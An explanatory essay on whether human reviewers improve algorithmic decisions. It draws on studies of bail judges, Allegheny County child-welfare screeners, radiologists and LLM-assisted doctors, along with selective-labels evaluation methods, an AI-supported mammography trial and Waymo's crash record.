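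Reviewers don't always catch a machine's mistakes, even when they have the chance. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied solely on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The city's police chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, a detective who distrusted every match would have been right far more often than one who trusted them. In London, officers assigned to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

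### Reviewers who know only what the machine knows

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested people who had a reason to correct a machine and an easy way to do it. The 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, read profiles of American high school students. Each profile gave nine facts, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Participants predicted the student's percentile rank in a national maths test and earned more money for more accurate predictions.

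Participants received a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. One group of 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it as much as they liked.

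The group that could not intervene did slightly better. Its predictions were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, against 18.0 in the group that could, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Rubber-stamping can't explain this, because participants who could intervene changed 63% of the recommendations. But they changed the worst quarter, those off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and when they did change them, they moved them less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

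This may be close to what we should expect, because the participants had the same nine facts as the model. When the model was badly wrong about a student, it was probably because the student was unusual for someone with that profile. Nothing on the screen would reveal this, so even a diligent participant had no more reason to doubt a terrible recommendation than a good one.

The experiment is limited evidence about a benefits office or a hospital. The participants weren't experts and never learned how well they had done. Sele and Chugunova say experts might make better adjustments, but suspect experts might also rely less on good advice. A real model may also use more information than its reviewer can absorb, which would leave the reviewer worse placed to catch its mistakes than these students were.

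Participants who had the option to intervene rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those without it. They also chose the algorithm over the human adviser more often (73% compared with 66%). A deployer that wants staff to accept a new system therefore has a reason to let them override it, whether or not their overrides improve its decisions.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with and without a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Using the score also led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

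Advice from a machine often improves human predictions. But a person with a machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone, and much of the disagreement about human review comes from using different comparisons. A hospital considering a diagnostic aid for its doctors will mostly care whether they do better with it than without it. For a law that adds a person to an automated decision, the comparison that matters is with the machine alone.

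The meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments to compare humans and AI working together with whichever of the two was better alone. On average, the combination did worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two brought gains when the humans were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

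The override formula predicts much the same pattern, since a reviewer of an accurate machine has few errors to correct and many correct decisions to change by mistake. But most of these experiments tested people who use AI as an aid, and few resemble the situation of an official with legal authority and a case file.

### Judges and doctors

Professionals have more training than online volunteers, and sometimes more information than the software. Their record of catching its mistakes is mixed, but not mainly because they accept its output without question.

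American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release, which keeps more people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green calls such overrides detrimental. The racial disparity is hard to defend, but the extra detention is less clearly an error, because a judge may put more weight on preventing crime than the score's designers did.

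Angelova, Dobbie and Yang directly studied the accuracy of bail judges' overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they developed statistical methods to deal with that. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges chose no better than at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

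This is probably the most useful finding about judges, because it suggests that only a few judges are good at overriding the machine. Giving every judge the same discretion produces the average result, which is poor. To get only the good overrides, a court would have to know which judges make them, and seniority or confidence may be a bad guide.

Many of the studies of doctors concern automation bias, in which a person either misses a problem because the system raised no alarm (an omission error) or follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error). Dratsch and colleagues tested mainly commission errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists a set of 40 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

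When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in only about 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the most experienced in 46%. The figures for wrong suggestions are roughly catch rates, and the share of right suggestions that the radiologists rejected is roughly the false override rate. With both rates at 20%, the least experienced group would lower the accuracy of any system that was right more than half the time. For the most experienced group, with rates of 46% and 18%, that threshold is about 72%.

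A good commercial system would presumably be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists might approach it differently. But the comparison between groups is still informative. The most experienced radiologists accepted good suggestions about as often as beginners did, and their advantage came almost entirely from catching bad ones.

General training in AI gives reviewers only limited protection against its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.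 Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors had more preparation than most laws on human oversight would require.

Studies of this kind usually include quite frequent machine errors so that there are enough to measure. Organisations that use such systems more often know only how often reviewers agree with the machine. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* discusses RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, so they never have to state their own judgement. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its warnings turn out to be correct (its positive predictive value).

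The two figures are less damning together than they sound, and the agreement rate alone can't show whether officials are rubber-stamping. That rate covers all assessments, including the low-risk ones. An official might also reasonably treat a prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending as a high risk if the crime is serious enough.

### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green uses the evidence to argue against the oversight laws. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

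He argues that a token reviewer is enough to evade a ban on solely automated decisions, and that people who can override an algorithm tend to do so badly. Policies that require meaningful input are the most demanding. Under them, reviewers must typically be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. But studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that showing people how a model works can make them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people all gave more weight to a defendant's risk, and less to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

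An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right for forecasts such as whether someone will reoffend, because a reviewer has little to check them against. It is less plausible for decisions that depend on a document, because a reviewer may need only a minute to confirm that a payslip contradicts the decision.

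Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight still makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt, and shifts the blame for the system's mistakes onto the employee who used it. His main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may only inform sentences that judges would have passed anyway.

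He doesn't want algorithms to run without humans. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could use the algorithm. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

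The demand for evidence is reasonable, since a deployer that relies on its reviewers should be able to show that they help. The advice to fix the algorithm is weaker, because it assumes that the agency knows what is wrong. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors even though nobody in charge knew at the time that the errors existed.

### What the call workers in Allegheny County knew

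Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each call, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, so that a social worker investigates, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to predict how likely a child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The worker sees a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool also labels the case a "mandatory" screen-in, although the worker can screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

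The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated scores from incomplete histories. Most of the scores were correct or nearly so, but some were far too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recognised the fault as an accidental experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and with what they did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

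The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases before and after it arrived, presumably because the county's capacity didn't change, but they chose different cases. Of the cases that would correctly carry the mandatory label, they screened in 58% before the tool and 71% afterwards.

The workers did not follow the displayed score blindly, as the cases with scores that were too low show best. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in about 30% of those whose score was not an underestimate and almost 60% of those whose true score was higher. For cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the screen-in rate was roughly the same whatever the displayed score, even when the fault had lowered the score for removal by more than 12 points. Workers who relied on the displayed score would have missed many of these cases.

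The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers sent 66% of all cases with the mandatory label to investigation, and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they were somewhat more sceptical of the false labels. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected for overestimates.

These numbers don't fit the override formula, because the label was not a decision about whether to investigate. Workers went against 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones, which would make them look like poor reviewers under the formula. But they were also supposed to consider other things, such as the contents of the call and whether someone had recently investigated the family, so screening out a case with a correct label wasn't necessarily an error. The recalculated score also isn't ground truth, only what the tool would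 have predicted with the right inputs.

The outcomes of the investigations give some independent support. After a social worker visited a family, the county decided whether to open a case and offer services. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened cases for more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, against 15% of the others. The call workers seem to have picked out families that a second professional also considered in need of help. This check covers only the families they sent for investigation, so it can't show how many children they missed.

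The workers could do this because they had information that the faulty tool lacked. They had heard or read the allegation, which was not among the tool's inputs. They could also see the county's records, where a family's history was intact even when the tool's query had returned a zero. A worker who opened the file and saw three earlier investigations could doubt a low score without understanding the model.

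De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had time to look at the records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They wonder whether people hired later would do as well, since reviewers can lose skills they don't practise, or never learn them. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault by showing the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the file.

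This is much better evidence about real review than a laboratory task with students, because the workers were experienced and the consequences were serious. But it only covers errors in which the tool used wrong information and the workers had the correct information. When a model's inputs are all correct and it still predicts wrongly, as in the experiment with student profiles, rereading those inputs may not help. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the related point that people can be expected to notice when an image classifier calls a dog a cat, but are less reliable at assessing which children are at risk or which defendants will appear in court.

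Allegheny is therefore compatible with the discouraging studies. Reviewers there had a separate source of information, as the best bail judges apparently did, while HMRC's temporary staff had little beyond the flight data that had produced the match. If a deployer's reviewers have only the information the system uses, Green's pessimism is probably justified. If they have more, removing them would be reckless, because software faults are common and the people who run the software may be the last to notice.

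### When the machine is better than the reviewer

Laws on human review mostly assume that the human is competent to correct the machine. In some areas of medicine, this is becoming doubtful. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, and presented it to the public in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Many medical AI systems receive all the facts about a patient at once and produce a diagnosis, but MAI-DxO has to gather them in stages. As Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, it simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise their hypotheses as the results come in.

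EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports a test of Microsoft's AI diagnostic system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

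The physicians were generalists who worked alone, so a team of specialists might have done much better on the hardest cases. But many patients see a generalist first, and a hospital that needed someone to approve each diagnosis would often have to use a generalist.

The study compared AI with doctors and didn't test doctors who review AI, so it gives neither a catch rate nor a false override rate. We can still estimate how many errors a reviewing doctor could fix. In 1,000 cases like the hardest ones, the system would get 170 wrong. A diagnosis is not a yes/no decision, so rejecting a wrong one doesn't supply the right one. If the doctor knew the right diagnosis in 36% of those 170 cases, the same rate as physicians working on their own, they would fix only about 61 errors, even if they overrode the system every time they had the right answer.

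To improve on the system's results, the same doctor would have to overturn fewer than 61 of its 830 correct diagnoses, or about 7%. Working alone, the doctor would get about 531 of those 830 wrong. They would therefore have to defer to the system in at least 470 of those 531 cases, while overruling it in all 61 cases where it was wrong and they were right. That would take remarkable insight into their own mistakes. The figure of 61 is also generous, because a case that the system gets wrong is probably hard for the doctor too.

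This becomes easier as the machine's lead shrinks. In another study in *Science*, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). By the same calculation, a reviewing doctor could wrongly overturn up to about 27% of the model's correct answers before review did more harm than good. But the study tested second opinions on paper, not decisions made in real time, as Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

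These calculations may underestimate what a reviewer can do, because they credit the doctor only for supplying the correct diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may know which blood test confirms it. A negative result would expose the error even if nobody yet knew the right answer, and the patient might be spared a dangerous treatment. Neither study addresses how often this would happen.

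The doctors in Microsoft's simulation also couldn't learn anything about a patient beyond what was in the case. In a hospital, a doctor may notice that the patient is confused about the date the pain began, or that the laboratory has mixed up two samples. The Allegheny workers had the same advantage over their tool, and a machine's better reasoning doesn't remove it. Overriding the machine because of such a fact can help a lot even when the doctor is much worse at diagnosis, but on these numbers, it is usually a mistake to override it just because the doctor would have given a different answer.

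A patient may have reasons to refuse a treatment even when the diagnosis is correct, and a doctor who changes the plan for that reason hasn't corrected an error. A simple comparison of the doctor's decisions with the machine's would count the change against the doctor, which would be odd.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. According to EconoTimes, the company has given no start date. The study could measure how often doctors are right when the system is wrong, replacing the generous assumption of 36%. But if the doctors never see the system's answer, the study won't show how often they would reject a correct one. A hospital needs both figures to know whether requiring a doctor's signature helps patients.

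## Measuring decisions by their outcomes

To learn how often its doctors are right when a machine is wrong, a hospital needs to know the correct diagnoses. It can often get them by waiting to see whether the patient recovers or returns with a disease that everybody missed. If it asked more doctors instead, it would have to know how good those doctors are. Similarly, a lender can see whether a borrower repays, and a court can see whether a defendant appears. These outcomes serve as ground truth, so whoever scores the decisions doesn't need to be better than the machine at making them.

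Measuring decisions by their outcomes works only if the outcome becomes visible whichever way the decision went, and soon enough for someone to act on it. The decision also mustn't change the outcome. Lending has problems with all three conditions. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A borrower may default in the fourth year of a five-year loan, by which time the lender may have replaced its software. And a lender that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

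The last problem is worse in child protection. Suppose a call worker in Allegheny County sends a case for investigation, and the help that follows prevents an injury. The county's records will show an investigated child who came to no harm, just as they would after a false alarm. Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for what would happen to a person under each possible decision, and we can observe only one of them. This is fairly harmless for a loan, because we know that someone without a loan can't default on it. But to judge the decision about the child, the county would need to know what would happen both with and without an investigation.

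### The applicants who never got a loan

Outcomes observed only for some decisions are called selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers decided on the applications, and the company wanted to know whether a model could do better. The repayment data showed what happened with loans that the officers had approved and the model would have refused, but there was no data on applicants the model would have approved and the officers had refused, because they never received loans.

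In a hypothetical example, a thousand people apply for a loan. Officers approve 600, of whom 72 default, a rate of 12%. A machine that later reviews the same applications would also approve 600 people, but not quite the same ones.

| Applicants | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and machine both approve | 500 | 50 |
| Only the officers approve | 100 | 22 |
| Only the machine approves | 100 | unknown |
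| Both refuse | 300 | unknown |

If the 100 people whom only the machine would approve had all repaid, its default rate would have been 50 out of 600, or 8.3%. If they had all defaulted, it would have been 150 out of 600, or 25%. The officers' 12% lies between the two, so the lender can't tell from its records whether the officers or the machine chooses better.

The officers and the machine approved 500 of the same applicants, so the comparison depends on the 100 others that each approved alone. Of the officers' 100, 22 defaulted. The machine chose better if fewer than 22 of its 100 would have defaulted, but this is unknown because those people never received loans.

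Applicants who look similar on paper may be a poor guide to the missing outcomes, because the officers may have refused people for reasons the form doesn't record. The shared approvals defaulted at a rate of 10%, which suggests that about 10 of the machine's 100 would have defaulted and that its decisions were much better than the officers'. But an applicant whose account of the business changed twice during the interview is a worse risk than the form suggests, while the form may be a fair guide if the officer refused the applicant because of their accent. Evaluations that ignore such unrecorded reasons are misleading, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy argue in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022).

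D’Amour gives a formula for how wide the uncertainty is when we count mistakes of both kinds, approving people who default and refusing people who would have repaid. Let *ℓ* be the cost of refusing a good payer relative to the cost of approving a defaulter. The gap between the best and the worst case for the machine is then

(1 + *ℓ*) × the share of applicants whom the officers refuse and the machine approves

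If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the range is 2 × 10% wide, or 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. Each of the 100 disputed applicants counts twice because the officers are wrong if the applicant would repay, and the machine is wrong if the applicant would default. In the example, the machine makes anywhere from 44 fewer mistakes than the officers to 156 more.

If a machine approves no one the officers refused, the share in the formula is zero and the lender can compare the two exactly. But the lender can't evaluate a machine that would approve people the officers refused. The mistakes also hurt different parties, as D'Amour points out. Approving a defaulter mostly hurts the lender, which sees the loss. Refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant, and the mistake doesn't appear in the lender's accounts. A lender that watches only its default rate could therefore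 be satisfied with a system that refuses hundreds of people who would have repaid.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

#### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Some loan officers approve more readily than others, so a lenient officer may lend to people similar to those a strict officer refuses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 600 of another 1,000. The lender takes the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and has the machine reject the 200 it rates riskiest. That leaves 600 borrowers to compare with the strict officer's 600. If 60 of the machine's borrowers defaulted and 72 of the strict officer's did, the machine chose better at the same approval rate.

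In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly used differences between judges to compare bail judges with an algorithm. The method assumes that lenient and strict decision-makers see similar cases. Courts suit it because they often assign cases to judges more or less by chance. The assumption fails at a bank that sends its difficult applications to its most experienced officer.

Even with perfect random assignment, the calculation leaves out the 200 people whom the lenient officer refused. The machine chooses only among applicants that officer approved, so the test measures how well it performs after human screening rather than on its own. If the machine alone would have approved some hopeless cases that any officer would spot, contraction won't reveal it. This matters little if the most lenient officer approves nearly everyone, but it matters quite a lot if all the officers refuse the same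 people.

#### Setting bounds

Another approach is to accept a range of possible answers and narrow it with an assumption that people can debate. In the loan example, the lender might assume that the disputed 100 are at least as likely to default as the shared approvals but no more than twice as likely. Between 10 and 20 of them would then default, which puts the machine's default rate between 10% and 11.7%, lower than the officers' rate. If the lender allows for three times the risk, the top of the range rises to 13.3%, and the machine could be worse than the officers. The machine does better as long as the disputed applicants are less than 2.2 times as likely to default as the shared approvals.

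This doesn't settle the matter, but it turns a vague worry about hidden information into a specific question. An evaluator can ask the loan officers, for instance, how often something in an interview makes an applicant look more than twice as risky as the form does. Rambachan and colleagues develop bounds for evaluating predictive algorithms in much more general settings. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) applies related reasoning to bail records in which judges released 69% of defendants and 13% failed to appear. For each release policy, it gives a single estimate that assumes the judges had no relevant unrecorded information, and bands around the estimate that allow for such information.

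Better statistics have not removed the need for such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers where the human saw more than the records contain. To get exact answers, it must assume that among people with the same records, approval was unrelated to how they would have turned out, and that everyone had some chance of either decision. The main reason people give for having an officer is that the officer knows useful things the records leave out, and the first assumption rules this out.

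#### Randomising whether the human sees the machine's advice

A lender or a court can also run an experiment in which humans make every decision but see the machine's recommendation in only a random half of the cases. This avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose loan officers without the recommendation approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 528 repay, and officers with it approve 600 of another 1,000, of whom 540 repay. The number of good payers in each group, *G*, is unknown, but it should be about the same in both because applicants were assigned at random. The officers without the recommendation wrongly refused *G* − 528 good payers, and those with it wrongly refused *G* − 540. Subtracting one from the other eliminates *G* and shows that the recommendation saved about 12 good payers from refusal. It also prevented about 12 defaults, since 72 borrowers defaulted without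 it and 60 with it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to their own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula then turns these predictions into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of the 1,891 cases.

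Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% of cases to about 75%, but didn't make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. These results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made the judge less harsh towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The average may therefore show no effect because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

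No part of the experiment let the score decide alone, so the results of doing that can only be bounded, but the bounds were narrow enough to be informative. Following the recommendations automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it, especially people who were not white. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, because that study compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County formula was harsher than the judge. In the cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail 36% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Some of the formula's poor performance may therefore be due to where its designers put the threshold, and a more lenient threshold on the same score might have done better.

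The verdict also depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to demand bail from someone who then commits a violent crime. The data do not clearly favour the judge if the violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, as many people would say it is.

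The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. This assumption fails if, for example, the judge tells a defendant that a computer expects them to skip their hearing, and the defendant attends to prove it wrong. D'Amour adds that the decision about one person must not affect another person's outcome. That is probably a safe assumption for bail hearings, but less so for a lender whose loans go to competing shops on the same street.

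#### Approving a random few

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the people the lender would normally refuse. If the lender approved a random 50 of the 100 disputed applicants and 8 of them defaulted, it could estimate that 16 of the whole 100 would have. The machine's default rate would then be about 11%, slightly better than the officers' 12%. Fifty loans is a small sample, and the machine's true rate could easily be above 12%, but the lender would have evidence about the disputed applicants that it lacked before. The main assumption is that the applicants are chosen at random and given loans of the usual size. The estimate becomes unreliable if officers quietly drop the worst names from the list or give the chosen applicants smaller loans.

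The standard statistical corrections for missing outcomes work only if everyone had some chance of approval. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this is rarely true, because humans never approve the people they find easiest to refuse. Approving some people by lottery gives everyone that chance.

Approving random cases that would normally be refused also raises ethical problems, and their seriousness varies a great deal with the decision. A lender that loses money on test loans is paying for information it wants, which is fine. But a borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record, after an officer had judged that they couldn't afford the loan. In bail, the harm may fall on someone who had no say in the decision. A court that released a random few of the defendants it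 considered dangerous would learn a lot about its judges' predictions, but eventually one of those defendants would harm someone, and the court would have to explain the experiment to the victim.

Making no test loans can also do harm, though the harm is less visible. If the officers are wrong about some group of applicants, no evidence of the mistake ever appears, and the group goes on being refused. The case for a lottery is strongest where the decision is in doubt and a mistake is easy to put right. The 100 applicants on whom the officers and the machine disagree are much better candidates than the 300 whom both refuse. DWP's random checks on low-risk benefit advances risk less harm than test loans, because they only delay payments that the department would normally make.

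### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening also has a selective-labels problem. When radiologists see something suspicious on a mammogram, they recall the woman for further tests and soon learn whether they were right. A woman with a clear result gets no further tests, but a cancer they missed will often cause symptoms before her next screening. Doctors call cancers found between screenings interval cancers. Some are new tumours that no one could have seen at the screening. Even so, if one of two large, similar groups of women has more interval cancers, its screening probably missed more cancers.

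*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports a Swedish trial that used this measure to judge a change in the screening process. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists read mammograms in both groups, so the trial is evidence about a new way of dividing the work between radiologists and AI, not about AI reading mammograms alone.

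The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the control group (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women), a difference of about 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the difference as a reduction. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study was "not powered to show superiority". They had set out to test whether AI support was worse by more than 20%, and they narrowly ruled that out, with an upper limit of 18%.

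That may be all a health service needs to know. An interim analysis in 2023 had already found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If screening with far less labour is not much worse, and may well be better, there is a good case for adopting it.

The trial also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly get a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms didn't increase. The higher sensitivity may not be stronger evidence than the interval cancers, though. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI-supported group and 260 in the control group, a difference of nearly 80, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group.

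Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had that many more cancers to begin with. Many of the extra ones were presumably tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, and finding them early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity. Somewhat reassuringly, the improvement held for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they started, which are more often harmless. Researchers would have to follow the women for longer to find out how much the early detection helps.

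The trial's workload figure came out in 2023, but the count of interval cancers, those found between two screenings, took until January 2026, three years after the last woman joined. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that Swedish women usually have a screening every 18 to 24 months, so the researchers could hardly have counted these cancers any faster. A hospital that buys a screening system in 2026 will probably get a newer version than the one in the trial.

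### Waymo's crash record

A driverless taxi makes decisions continuously, and a bad one may cause a crash, which is easy to observe. There are no refused applicants whose outcomes remain unknown. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest such service in the United States, publishes its crash record alongside estimates for human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, than human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

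Crash rates for automated cars and human drivers are hard to compare because people usually don't report minor crashes, such as scraping a bollard. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that operators of automated cars must report crashes to the federal government under rules that don't apply to ordinary drivers, whose crashes enter the statistics through police reports. To make the figures comparable, the researchers read descriptions of the automated cars' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% met that test, even counting the doubtful ones. Measuring outcomes therefore still required human judgment, although it is much easier to judge whether someone would report a crash than whether the car should have braked earlier.

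On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Teoh and colleagues work for an organisation independent of Waymo and used a stricter method, so their result is good evidence that the cars are safer on average. The exact percentage is less certain, and it covers a different kind of crash from Waymo's own figure of 82%.

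Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that in Austin, the fourth market in the study, Waymo's cars crashed more often than human drivers. The difference could be due to chance if the cars had driven few miles there. But a real problem in Austin would hardly change a pooled figure, because Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of the miles in Waymo's own total.

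Freeways are a more serious example. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The department's reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and to corrections that didn't solve the problem. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

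A crash statistic counts such an incident as a success, because the car drove another few miles without crashing. Even crashes in construction zones might not have noticeably changed the statistic. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18, and that one mile in a thousand passes a construction zone. If the cars were ten times as dangerous as humans on those miles, they would have about one extra crash, and the reduction in crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo also said in an earlier edition of its safety data that its human benchmarks were for surface streets, and it only began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Most of the 270 million miles are therefore weak evidence about how the cars behave at 65 miles an hour next to a road crew.

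Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, raises a different problem. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by cars that have since changed. This is hard to avoid because serious crashes are rare. A company needs a very large number of miles to measure them, and the longer it collects miles, the older the average mile becomes. Counting only the miles since the last major update would keep the data current but might leave too few serious crashes to learn anything.

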